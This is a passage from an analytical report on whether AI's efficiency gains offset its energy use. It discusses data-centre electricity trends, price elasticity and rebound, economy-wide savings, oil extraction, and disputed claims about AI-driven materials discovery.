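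Koomey and his colleagues said in 2020 that the remaining efficiency savings could hold electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of demand for computing, which would take about three years at the previous decade's pace. They were roughly right, at least for the United States. According to figures collected in Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, American data centres used 76 TWh in 2018, just under 2 percent of the country's electricity, and 176 TWh in 2023. Koomey notes in *New report out today* (2026) that the share was still about 2 percent in 2020 and had reached 4.4 percent by 2023.

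The end date of the worldwide plateau is less certain. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites IEA data in which growth picks up to 12 percent a year from 2017, before the *Science* study's period ended. Estimates for the early 2020s range from 240 to 500 TWh.

Even in the plateau years, efficiency gains only kept electricity use level. Energy per compute instance fell about sixfold while compute use rose 6.5-fold, as the rule predicts for an elasticity of about 1. But smartphones and streaming video would have increased demand anyway, so the response to price was probably weaker than this elasticity suggests, and efficiency probably prevented a great deal of electricity consumption.

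### Fifteen times as many tasks

The same arithmetic gives a larger effect for AI. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 and total electricity use rose by half, AI systems must have completed 10 × 1.5 = 15 times as many tasks. That would imply an elasticity of about 1.2 and a mild backfire, meaning that usage grew by more than efficiency did.

But the IEA's tenfold figure compares tasks of the same kind, such as one short text answer with another, and the mix of tasks is changing quickly. Video generation, long chains of reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. Suppose that a year ago every request was a simple query, and that now one request in a hundred goes to an agent that uses 500 times as much energy as a simple query does today. Although a simple query now uses a tenth of the energy it did then, average energy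 per request has fallen by only 40 percent. A 50 percent rise in total electricity use then means 2.5 times as many requests, rather than the fifteen times as many it would mean if every request were still a simple query. The 2.5-fold increase is close to the threefold rise in active users that large AI providers reported to the IEA.

Simple queries account for a small part of AI's energy use. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a short AI-generated text would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 3 percent of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. S&P Global reports that Google said the energy needed for a Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. But such prompts no longer drive the growth in AI's energy use. Data centres use energy to train models in addition to handling customers' requests.

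Neither the 15 nor the 2.5 measures rebound, because some of the growth in AI use would have happened without any efficiency gain. Many of the new users came because they had heard of AI or their employer had bought it, and agents spread because models became good enough to do useful work alone.

Some of this use would have been impractical without the efficiency gains, though. Suppose a simple query takes 0.3 watt-hours today and an agent's job takes 150. Two years ago, at a hundred times the energy, the same job would have needed 15 kilowatt-hours, about half of what an American home uses in a day, and tied up expensive chips for much longer. Hardly anyone would have paid for that to fix a software bug. An estimate of how existing customers respond to a price cut won't capture demand for products that efficiency gains made possible.

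Wiesner and colleagues argue that demand in earlier waves of computing levelled off because people can watch only so many videos, whereas a reasoning model gives better answers the more computing it gets. They think even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would go into deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

Unlike video, an AI agent doesn't need anyone's attention while it works. But customers still have budgets, and a better answer is not always worth its price. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that most use goes to models well below the most capable ones, and that customers settle for cheap models for translation or trivia. Demand can therefore level off for individual uses, even if people keep finding new uses for AI.

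### How customers respond to lower prices

The best price data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models and pay by the *token*, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. Demirer and colleagues compared prices for openly available models sold by several providers, so that price varied but quality did not. Across more than 32,000 daily observations, a provider that charged 1 percent less sold about 1.1 percent more tokens. Much of the increase comes from other providers of the same model, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper providers. Demand across the whole market must therefore be less sensitive to price, so the researchers conclude that backfire is unlikely in the short run. They leave open whether it will happen in the long run, because firms take time to decide what to use AI for.

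*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides a newer estimate. It compares different models, adjusting for their abilities, and puts the elasticity for a typical model at about 0.7. This figure could be too low, because expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a company facing an elasticity below 1 could earn more by raising its price, which makes the figure hard to reconcile with how AI companies behave. Like the previous estimate, this one includes customers who merely switch.

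In summer 2026 OpenAI discounted two new models on OpenRouter for nineteen days, one by up to 60 percent and the other by up to 90 percent. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for the first and 13.8-fold for the second, while use of a third model at full price rose only about 10 percent. Taken at face value, these increases imply price elasticities of 1.9 and 1.1, which would fit the Jevons paradox in the title.

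It is probably wrong to conclude that the discounts increased total token use. Both models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began and would have gained users anyway, and they were used even more in the days after the promotion than during it. More importantly, OpenAI's token volume roughly doubled while its share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 7.1 to 12.4 percent, so total volume there can have grown by only about 15 percent. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, OpenRouter has grown by an average of 7 percent a week since early 2024, which would produce about 20 percent over the same interval. The discounts moved many tokens from one company to another, but there is no clear sign that they increased the total.

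Changes in total spending offer another test of whether elasticity is above 1. When the price falls, customers spend more in total if elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on cryptocurrency mining that also performs useful computation, proves this relation and predicts that demand for AI will be elastic, but does not measure it.

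Data from the payments company Ramp for the summer of 2026 suggest the opposite. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the price American businesses pay per token had fallen 41 percent since March. Between the start of August and early September, OpenAI's price dropped 38 percent and Anthropic's 22 percent. The top 1 percent of spenders, who account for most of the two companies' business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. If their prices fell by 22 to 38 percent, they bought 15 to 45 percent more tokens, which implies an elasticity of 0.6 to 0.8. That range is consistent with the estimate of 0.7, but one month of data is weak evidence, and part of the fall in price came from employers steering staff to cheaper models.

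For existing customers over weeks or months, then, elasticity is probably somewhat below 1. Over years, most of the growth has come from developers, who mostly chose better models at the old price over the old quality at a lower one. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as able as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. The average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant through 2025. Predictions of AI's energy use based on the falling cost of older tasks miss this shift to better models.

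### AI that makes AI more efficient

Arguments like Hassabis's raise the special case in which AI itself finds the efficiency gains. The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds further changes on the best ones. AlphaEvolve works only where software can score the result, which is easy to do for computing efficiency.

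AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, where a server can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a way to split up large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI models. This made a key part of Gemini's training software 23 percent faster and cut total training time by 1 percent. These savings are valuable at Google's scale, but at 50 percent annual growth, demand would absorb a 0.7 percent gain in about six days.

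AI also helps design the chips. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip. An older DeepMind system, AlphaChip, has arranged blocks of circuitry on several generations of these chips since 2020. Google reports that AlphaChip's layouts have shorter wiring than its engineers' layouts, which tends to save power. Other chip researchers have disputed how much better the method is than existing software. There is no published figure for the electricity saved in either case.

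Individual results like these understate AI's contribution if AI also speeds up the everyday research behind the tenfold annual gains. Engineers now use AI for much of their programming, so some of those gains must be partly due to AI. Nobody has measured its share, but for total energy use it hardly matters whether an improvement came from a person or a model, because customers respond to the price.

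Google presented the 0.7 percent as a way to complete more tasks on the same machines, as one would expect of a company short of capacity. According to S&P Global, 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, drawing 4 MW, can replace 8,000 chips of the previous generation, drawing 15 MW. The owner of a 15 MW site could make the swap and return 11 MW to the grid, or use that power to run 5,500 more Blackwells and do almost four times as much computing as before. New grid connections take years, so few owners would give up power they already have. As long as customers are waiting, the supply of chips and electricity determines total energy use, and efficiency gains increase the amount of AI work done with that energy.

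S&P Global expects efficiency to reduce the new capacity the world needs by perhaps tens of percent, but not to offset AI's growth. Freed capacity would stand idle only if demand weakened, and the spending cuts Ramp recorded show that it could. Wiesner and colleagues recommend that governments cap the energy available to data centres, or set a tax high enough that only valuable uses remain worth paying for. Under a cap, a tenfold efficiency gain would still give customers ten times as many answers with the same energy.

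## Energy saved and energy added when AI is used across the economy

Hassabis's prediction will come true only if AI saves more energy in factories, vehicles and buildings than data centres consume. In theory it could save enough, but most estimates of the potential savings leave out what people do with the time and money AI saves them, and that could determine whether energy use rises or falls.

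### What existing applications could save

Spencer and Singh estimate that AI applications already on the market could save 13.5 EJ (3,750 TWh) a year by 2035 if whole sectors adopted them. That is about 3 percent of the world's final energy, the energy delivered to users, and roughly what Indonesia consumes. Their central projection for the energy use of all data centres in 2035 is 1,193 TWh, and their other cases range from 942 to 1,637 TWh. The potential saving is therefore about three times the central projection and more than twice the highest.

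Most of the savings are fuel, whereas data centres use electricity, so the two amounts cannot be compared directly. If gas plants supplied all of that electricity, they would burn about 2,400 TWh of fuel, which is still much less than the potential saving.

Industry accounts for 8 of the 13.5 EJ. Cameras with image recognition catch defects early, so a factory wastes less material, and software that learns from sensors across a plant can adjust the whole process at once. At a Brazilian steelworks, an AI tool forecasts blast furnace temperatures so operators can use less fuel per ton of iron. Improvements like these could cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percent in energy-intensive industries.

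Transport and buildings make up the rest. According to Altiorem's *Energy and AI*, a summary of the IEA's 2025 report, software that coaches drivers can cut fuel use by 2 to 10 percent, and autonomous trucks have used 10 to 20 percent less fuel. Widespread adoption could save over 1.5 EJ in road freight, about 4 percent of the sector's energy use. In buildings, AI mostly controls heating, ventilation and cooling.

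### Why the potential is not a forecast

The world would save 13.5 EJ if the results of successful case studies held across entire sectors, but most successes so far have been single projects. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* scenarios include data centres' demand but not these potential savings.

Energy companies told the agency that their biggest obstacle is a lack of digital skills. Utilities and oil, gas and mining companies employ 40 percent fewer AI professionals, as a share of staff, than industries such as finance and technology. Data are also scarce. Only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption comes under policies that make electricity data openly available, and much of the equipment can't supply data. About 43 percent of electricity meters and 10 to 15 percent of gas meters are smart meters, and just over a quarter of cars have a digital connection. A steelworks or an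 office block may keep its equipment for decades, so ten years is a short time to replace it with equipment that can supply data.

On the central projection, achieving 32 percent of the potential savings would offset the electricity that data centres use. If rebound cancelled 58 percent of the savings, which is the average in the models that Brockway and colleagues reviewed, companies would have to achieve about three-quarters of the potential to break even.

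### A larger economy uses more energy

AI may also make workers more productive, and richer people buy more things that take energy to make and run. To estimate the economic growth, economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, started from experiments on how much faster people complete tasks with AI. They scaled the results up to whole industries and accounted for trade between them. They estimated that world economic output would be 1.3 to 3.8 percent higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The IEA then ran its energy models with the larger economy.

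The IEA summarises the result as a 1 to 4 percent increase in energy demand, but its detailed chapter gives 0.9 to 2.6 percent, or 6 to 19 EJ. The chapter's range is probably the better one, since 1 to 4 percent looks more like the range for economic output. Energy demand rises less than output because most of the extra growth comes from services such as finance and software, especially in rich countries.

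| Effect on world energy demand in 2035 | EJ |
|---|---|
| Data centres, central projection | +4.3 |
| Savings, if fully achieved | −13.5 |
| Extra economic growth due to AI | +6 to +19 |
| Rough total | −3 to +10 |

Spencer and Singh warn against adding these figures, because they differ in scope and certainty. For instance, the growth estimate includes energy lost in power stations, but the other two don't. Reducing the growth estimate by about a third to correct for that gives a total between −5 and +4 EJ, so AI could still raise or lower demand. If companies achieve only half the savings, demand rises across the whole range.

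People would get more goods and services for this extra energy, so it arguably isn't wasted. That is a good reason to welcome the growth, but power plants and mines would still have to supply the energy.

### From occupations to energy use

*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines energy savings and extra activity in one calculation for the United States. It measures energy in quads (quadrillion British thermal units). One quad is about 293 TWh, or slightly more than 1 EJ.

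They start with published scores for 923 occupations. Each score is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up substantially, alone or with additional software. They assign each occupation to one of three sectors, based on where people do the work: commercial buildings, industry, or freight and other commercial transport. Then they multiply each sector's energy use by the average score of its workers. American industry uses 18.9 quads and its workers' average score is 24 percent, so they count 4.5 quads as exposed to AI. The three sectors together have 12.1 quads of exposed energy.

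This step is crude, since an office needs just as much heating when its accountants work faster. He and colleagues therefore repeat it with less weight on desk jobs. This lowers exposed energy in commercial buildings from 4.2 quads to 1.2 but hardly changes the final result.

For each sector they then calculate the change in energy use, ΔE:

ΔE = aE[(1 − h)(1 + r) − 1] + E_new

- *E* is the exposed energy.
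- *a* is the share of the possible adoption that has happened, from 0 to 1.
- *h* is the share of energy that AI saves per unit of output.
- *r* is the increase in output that follows because AI makes it cheaper.
- E_new is energy for activities that did not exist before AI.

Suppose AI saves trucking companies 20 percent of their fuel per ton carried, and all of them adopt it. Then *h* is 0.2 and *a* is 1. If cheaper trucking leads customers to ship 10 percent more, fuel use falls by 12 percent, to 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of what it was. If they ship 60 percent more, fuel use rises by 28 percent, to 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 times what it was. Leaving new activities aside, fuel use stays the same when *r* = *h*/(1 − *h*), which here is 0.2/0.8, or 25 percent more freight.

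He and colleagues assume that AI saves more energy and increases output more where it replaces a worker than where it assists one. They also assume that lower costs raise demand strongly in industry and transport but weakly in commercial buildings, because cheaper air conditioning doesn't make a company want much more office space. They draw 10,000 random combinations of values from their assumed ranges, with full adoption and E_new set to zero.

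| Sector | Exposed energy (quads) | Median change (quads) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 4.2 | −0.22 | −0.50 to +0.08 |
| Industry | 4.5 | +1.25 | +0.49 to +2.19 |
| Freight and commercial transport | 3.4 | +1.12 | +0.40 to +2.02 |
| Total | 12.1 | +2.16 | +0.52 to +4.12 |

The total increase is about 630 TWh a year, compared with 176 TWh (0.6 quads) for American data centres in 2023. The gap may narrow, because full adoption is years away and data centres are growing. He and colleagues cite forecasts that American data centres could use 325 to 580 TWh a year by 2028.

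Industry has the largest energy savings of any sector in the IEA's estimate, but the largest increase in energy use in He and colleagues' study. The IEA leaves out any extra production that cheaper manufacturing might cause, whereas He and colleagues assume a lot of it.

### How much rests on the assumed response

Nobody has yet measured rebound from AI in these sectors. He et al. take their ranges from research on earlier technologies, including ride-hailing, which is a poor guide to freight.

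The main model also uses the borrowed numbers in a questionable way. Most studies express rebound as a share of the expected energy saving, but *r* is the increase in output, which is usually much smaller. In the trucking example, a rebound of 55 percent would mean only 14 percent more freight. The model takes 55 percent as the most likely increase in output where AI replaces workers, then roughly doubles it for industry and transport. With average inputs, AI saves 21 percent of the energy per unit of transport, and transport grows by 69 percent. That is equivalent to a rebound of about 260 percent, four times the average Brockway and colleagues found for efficiency improvements by producers.

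He and colleagues also report that a stricter conversion halves the total to about 1.1 quads. In a simpler check, with the same energy savings but rebound of 65 percent in all three sectors (the average for producers), AI instead reduces American energy use by about 0.7 quads.

The response could be larger, though, because rebound studies mostly look at machines that save fuel, and AI can also save wages. If drivers account for 40 percent of the cost of trucking, self-driving trucks could cut the price by 40 percent. Customers who spend the same amount would then ship 67 percent more, which is almost exactly the average the model uses. That assumption is reasonable for driverless trucks but much less reasonable for software that helps a dispatcher plan routes, and the occupation scores are based on what language models can do with text.

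Energy use rises in over 99 percent of the random draws for industry and transport, but that doesn't mean a rise is 99 percent likely. A sector's energy use rises only if its demand multiplier (the factor by which He and colleagues scale its response) exceeds roughly 0.8. They chose a range of 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport and 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings, so the ranges nearly determine whether energy use rises or falls.

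Full adoption is also far off, and at a quarter of that level the increase shrinks to 0.54 quads. Records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work cover about 17 percent of tasks in commercial buildings but under 1 percent in industry and transport. Multiplying the energy exposed to this use by the model's average effects gives a small saving in buildings, which an increase elsewhere roughly cancels out. So for now, AI's effect on energy use in the United States is mostly the electricity that data centres consume. A large increase elsewhere is plausible if AI makes freight and manufacturing much cheaper. Otherwise, He and colleagues' central estimate is probably too high.

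### A more favourable estimate and its critics

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, are much more hopeful about the climate. They estimate that by 2035 AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year in just three sectors, while data centres would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion. Their estimate of the added emissions is cautious, since even its low end is above the roughly 0.35 billion tonnes the IEA expects from data centres in 2035.

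Very little of the reduction comes from using less energy. Between 0.9 and 3 billion tonnes come from people replacing meat and dairy with alternative proteins, which AI is supposed to make tastier and cheaper. Another 1.8 billion come from getting up to 20 percent more electricity out of solar and wind farms, mainly through better forecasting and grid management. That would add to the power supply, which AI needs, but 20 percent seems high, since better forecasting doesn't increase the amount of wind. The remaining 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes come from car sharing and cheaper electric vehicles.

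Stern and colleagues estimate how quickly people would switch by rating how affordable, attractive and accessible each alternative would be with and without AI, then reading its market share off a growth curve based on earlier technologies. In the most ambitious case, alternative proteins reach 27 to 50 percent of the market, compared with 8 to 14 percent without AI. The result depends on judgements about products that don't yet exist. The researchers leave out rebound effects and AI's use in polluting industries, and they haven't released their data. In material published with the paper, Systemiq, the consultancy where several of them work, warns that companies may have little commercial reason to use AI in these ways unless governments step in.

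The evidence behind corporate claims is often weaker. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) audited 154 statements by companies and institutions about AI's climate benefits. Only 26 percent cited published academic research, and 36 percent cited nothing. Google had repeatedly claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. Joshi traced that figure to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated it from experience with its clients.

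Beyond Fossil Fuels, the campaign network that published the audit, went further by calling 74 percent of the claims "unproven" in the headline of *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026). That figure covers every claim without an academic citation, including some with other evidence. A missing citation is a reason for doubt, but the energy savings can still be real. Stern and colleagues' estimate is among the most speculative, even though it appeared in a journal.

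Joshi's more important finding supports Marcus's objection that the AI that saves energy is mostly different from the AI that uses it. Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot or image generator had produced a substantial, verified cut in emissions. In scenarios from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity in 2030 as older kinds of AI. Spencer and Singh agree that the specialised models used in factories and power grids typically need far less energy than the largest language models. They add that the two kinds of model are connected, because network designs developed for language models have improved predictions of how materials behave.

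### AI in oil and gas extraction

The oil industry also uses AI to find and extract more fuel. Chevron, ExxonMobil, Aramco and Abu Dhabi's ADNOC say it helps them identify places to drill and get more out of existing fields, according to Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026). Service companies such as Halliburton use it to guide drilling and place wells.

The largest figure comes from *Every last drop*, an AI-assisted analysis of existing oil fields by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. It estimates that better recovery could yield an extra 470 billion to over 1 trillion barrels of oil. A trillion barrels is more than 25 years of world consumption. The head of the American Petroleum Institute said "the sky is the limit in terms of the production" in Axios' *AI could unleash a trillion more barrels of oil* (2025).

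AI plays a smaller part in this than the headlines suggest. The software identifies fields that produce less than they could, but companies must still spend heavily to extract the oil with established methods. Wood Mackenzie itself cautions that much of it may not be worth extracting. Energi Media's *A trillion more barrels of oil* reports that Joshi doubts the software could make a trillion barrels recoverable, and that he also objects to the aim. Burning that much oil would release about 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

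If AI led companies to extract 1 percent of the trillion barrels over ten years, they would produce a billion barrels a year, or about 6 EJ, nearly half of the potential savings the IEA estimates. Some of this oil would replace oil from elsewhere, and the rest would add to consumption by making fuel cheaper.

Extra oil and gas count in AI's favour as additions to the energy supply, even though they count against it on climate grounds. They would do little for data centres, however, because few power plants burn oil and developers who want to generate power from gas are usually waiting for turbines.

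### Savings in the wrong place or form

Much of the 13.5 EJ saved can't power data centres either. Coal saved at a Brazilian steelworks, or diesel saved by a truck, can't run a server in Virginia. Saved electricity helps only if it is on the same grid as a data centre and available when the data centre needs it.

Commercial buildings are more likely to be near large data centres. In the United States, 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), an IEA presentation. The saving of 0.22 quads in commercial buildings estimated by He and colleagues is about 64 TWh a year. Even if all of it were electricity (part of it is gas), it would cover only about a year and a half of growth in the electricity use of American data centres, which rose by roughly 41 TWh in 2025.

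AI can do more for data centres by making better use of the grid than by saving energy. In eight European countries, an AI system adjusts 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings and can reduce demand by 2 GW when the grid is short of power. The IEA estimates that widespread use of existing AI applications in the electricity sector could free 175 GW of transmission capacity. It expects the world's data centres to add about 112 GW of capacity between 2025 and 2030. The freed transmission capacity would be more than enough for this growth if the lines ran to the right places and there were power plants to feed them.

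Utilities would have to install this software, and many have a reason not to. Regulators often let them earn a fixed return on what they spend on physical equipment, so a utility can make more money by building a new line than by getting more out of an old one.

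## What AI has contributed to discovering energy technologies and materials

By 2026 Hassabis based much of his case on discovery. Researchers have already used AI to propose hundreds of thousands of crystals, steady the plasma in a fusion experiment and help locate copper and underground heat. Very little of this work has yet produced electricity or equipment that anyone can buy. Progress has been fastest where researchers can check the AI's suggestions quickly and cheaply.

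### From a predicted crystal to a product

AI has contributed most to the first stage of developing a new material for batteries or power lines, which is proposing an arrangement of atoms. A computer can do much of the checking at this stage. Researchers then have to make a sample, measure its properties and build it into a working device, and a manufacturer has to produce the material cheaply and show that it lasts.

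The computer checks whether a proposed crystal is stable, meaning that its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. Suppose elements A and B already form two compounds, A₃B with an energy of −0.20 electronvolts (eV) per atom and AB₃ with −0.30. The computer compares a new compound AB with an equal mixture of the two, which averages −0.25. If AB has an energy of −0.27, it is stable by 0.02 eV per atom, but at −0.23 it should break down into the other two. The lowest energies across all compositions form a boundary called the *convex hull*, and stable compounds lie on it.

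Researchers usually calculate the energies of candidate materials with density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics that is too slow for billions of candidates. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) described a faster method from Google DeepMind called GNoME. It generated over a billion candidates, mostly by swapping atoms in known crystals, and used a neural network to estimate their energies. The researchers ran the slow calculation only on the promising ones and used the results to train the network for the next round. The share of the network's picks that the calculation confirmed as stable rose from less than 6 percent at first to more than 80 percent after six rounds.

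GNoME found 2.2 million crystal structures that were stable compared with the materials in existing databases. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when also compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, which is good evidence that the method finds real compounds, although those laboratories made them without using GNoME.

### The dispute over what was new

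In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined part of the database and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. About 11 percent of its 384,870 entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which are unsuitable for batteries. All ten entries they drew at random closely resembled known crystals.

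Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection concerns *compositional disorder*, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. Terbium and samarium atoms are so alike that they would almost certainly mix, but GNoME lists a compound in which each has its own position. The calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero, where an ordered arrangement can be slightly more stable than a mixed one. Furnace heat favours mixing, because the atoms have far more ways to be mixed than sorted. Cheetham and Seshadri found signs of artificial ordering throughout the GNoME database. Its four most common symmetry types, which make up a third of all entries, lack a centre of symmetry, as crystals often do when similar atoms are artificially sorted. In the main database of known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1 percent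 of the crystals.

DeepMind stood by "all claims" in the GNoME paper, according to Silicon Republic. Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, described new chlorides that chemists had made with the help of its stability predictions, though a few chlorides are a modest result from 381,000 predictions. The essay *the alphafold moment for materials is not any time soon* therefore overstates the case against GNoME when it says that, to its author's knowledge, no new material has emerged from it.

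The same problem affected the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that mixes powders, heats them and identifies the product by X-ray diffraction. Software chooses the recipes and interprets the X-ray patterns. In November 2023 the A-Lab's team reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Leeman, Liu and colleagues reanalysed the patterns in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the 41 was new. Around two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the software had misidentified as the ordered versions the A-Lab was trying to make. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the software's analysis was "completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that a person could analyse the samples better,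 but that the aim had been to show what a laboratory could do by itself.

The A-Lab's team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later rechecked the patterns by hand and published *Author Correction* in *Nature*, upholding 36 of the 40 successes and calling the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". The correction doesn't fully settle the dispute, because it counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success and the critics don't. The work is still an impressive feat of automation, but there is little evidence of discovery. A program described in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* has since found close matches to the A-Lab's crystals in the database of known structures within seconds, so mistaking known materials for new ones should be easy to avoid.

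### What laboratories have made since

The best recent test of database predictions is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann et al., 2026), in which a University of Florida team melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. Only three were new compounds that formed a predicted structure. A fourth formed a new structure, but not the predicted one, and its composition had appeared in a 1974 paper. Ten came out disordered, and many of the rest separated into several known substances. The team used only arc melting, which is fast, so some of the compounds that failed to form might do so under gentler conditions.

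Some of these failures were predictable. An existing model estimates from the chemical formula alone how likely a compound is to be disordered. It gave nine of the ten disordered samples a probability above 50 percent, and the three new compounds about 20 percent. Better software can therefore remove disorder as a common cause of failure. It can still leave another common cause in place, because several compounds that the model rated very unlikely to be disordered failed by separating into other substances.

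Chemists' knowledge seems to help a great deal. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers searched a single well-understood family of compounds, tried to make 16 of them, and produced 15 in the predicted form. In another project, researchers tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides, and none formed. These results mostly support Smit and Garcia (2026), who argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that data are too scarce and synthesis too complicated for AI to manage without chemical insight.

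AI laboratories have started to work on the later stages. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) reports about a thousand reactions run in the A-Lab to predict the temperature at which pairs of powders begin to react. Knowing this temperature would help a chemist make a predicted crystal. The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, though a spilled sample can still stop it until a graduate student responds to an alert.

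Periodic Labs, a start-up with $300 million in seed funding, is working on interpreting the measurements. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab paper, founded it with Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI. In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model trained on its own laboratory's data to read X-ray diffraction patterns, the step where the A-Lab's software made errors. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) ("After mathematics, AI should go to the laboratory") reports that the model outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark.

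Superconductors are the clearest success of 2026. ElementsClaw, an AI agent built by two Chinese universities and Alibaba's research academy, screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of GPU time and picked out 68,000 possible superconductors. The researchers made four of them, including one the system had designed from scratch, and all four superconduct, according to 赵 (2026), *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* ("Scholars use AI to predict superconducting materials; four have been made and superconduct"). A team led by Aalto University in Finland predicted two more with machine learning and quantum calculations, and physicists at Rice University made and confirmed them. Theory had predicted only about 20 of the more than 7,000 known superconductors, according to China's *Science and Technology Daily* (2026). Six confirmed predictions within a few months is therefore a change in how people find these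 materials.

None of the six would help a power company, though. The best of ElementsClaw's four superconducts only below 6.5 kelvin (about −267°C). The record at normal pressure is 151 kelvin (−122°C), which University of Houston physicists set in March 2026 by briefly squeezing a compound known since 1993, according to the newsletter *The Lattice*. Physicists have no agreed theory of why that family of compounds superconducts at such high temperatures, so a model trained on known superconductors may be poor at predicting a room-temperature one.

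A few materials have reached the device stage. Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery* reports that Microsoft's software cut 32 million candidates for a battery material to 23 in 80 hours, and that researchers tested one in a working battery. The material, announced in January 2024, replaces much of the lithium with sodium. Later that year, the British company Materials Nexus said it had designed and made a permanent magnet without rare earths in three months. In solar power, Jianchang Wu, Christoph Brabec and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2024 that they had used machine learning to choose molecules for one layer of a perovskite cell. They made and tested about 150, and the best raised the cell's efficiency by about two percentage points, to 26.2 percent. The model learned from measurements on finished cells, so it searched directly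 for molecules that improve cell performance. However, perovskite cells tend to degrade outdoors, and proving that one lasts for decades takes a long time.

AI companies would benefit directly from a material that carries heat out of stacked chips. It would allow memory and processors to sit on top of each other, which would save much of the energy spent on moving data between them. The start-up Discovered Materials asked seven recent language models to find such a material in its *Material Discovery Bench*. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four new materials per run that passed the benchmark's computer checks. Only one material from all seven models had a plausible recipe for making it. Vals AI's *Two Room-Temperature Antiferromagnetic Semiconductor Candidates* (2026) describes two magnets that a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents proposed for future computer memory. One is a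 new compound that exists only in calculations, and chemists first made the other in 1999.

In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in a 2024 paper on AI and materials research, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had reported that scientists at a large company who received an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. These results seemed to show that AI was already speeding up the whole process from idea to product. Prominent economists praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely. Its figures are not usable as evidence, and no comparable study of materials research has replaced it.

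### Controlling a fusion plasma

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. The fuel has to be heated to over 100 million degrees, where it is a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. A *tokamak* uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from the walls of a ring-shaped chamber. A vertically stretched plasma performs better but drifts up or down within milliseconds, so a controller has to adjust the magnets constantly.

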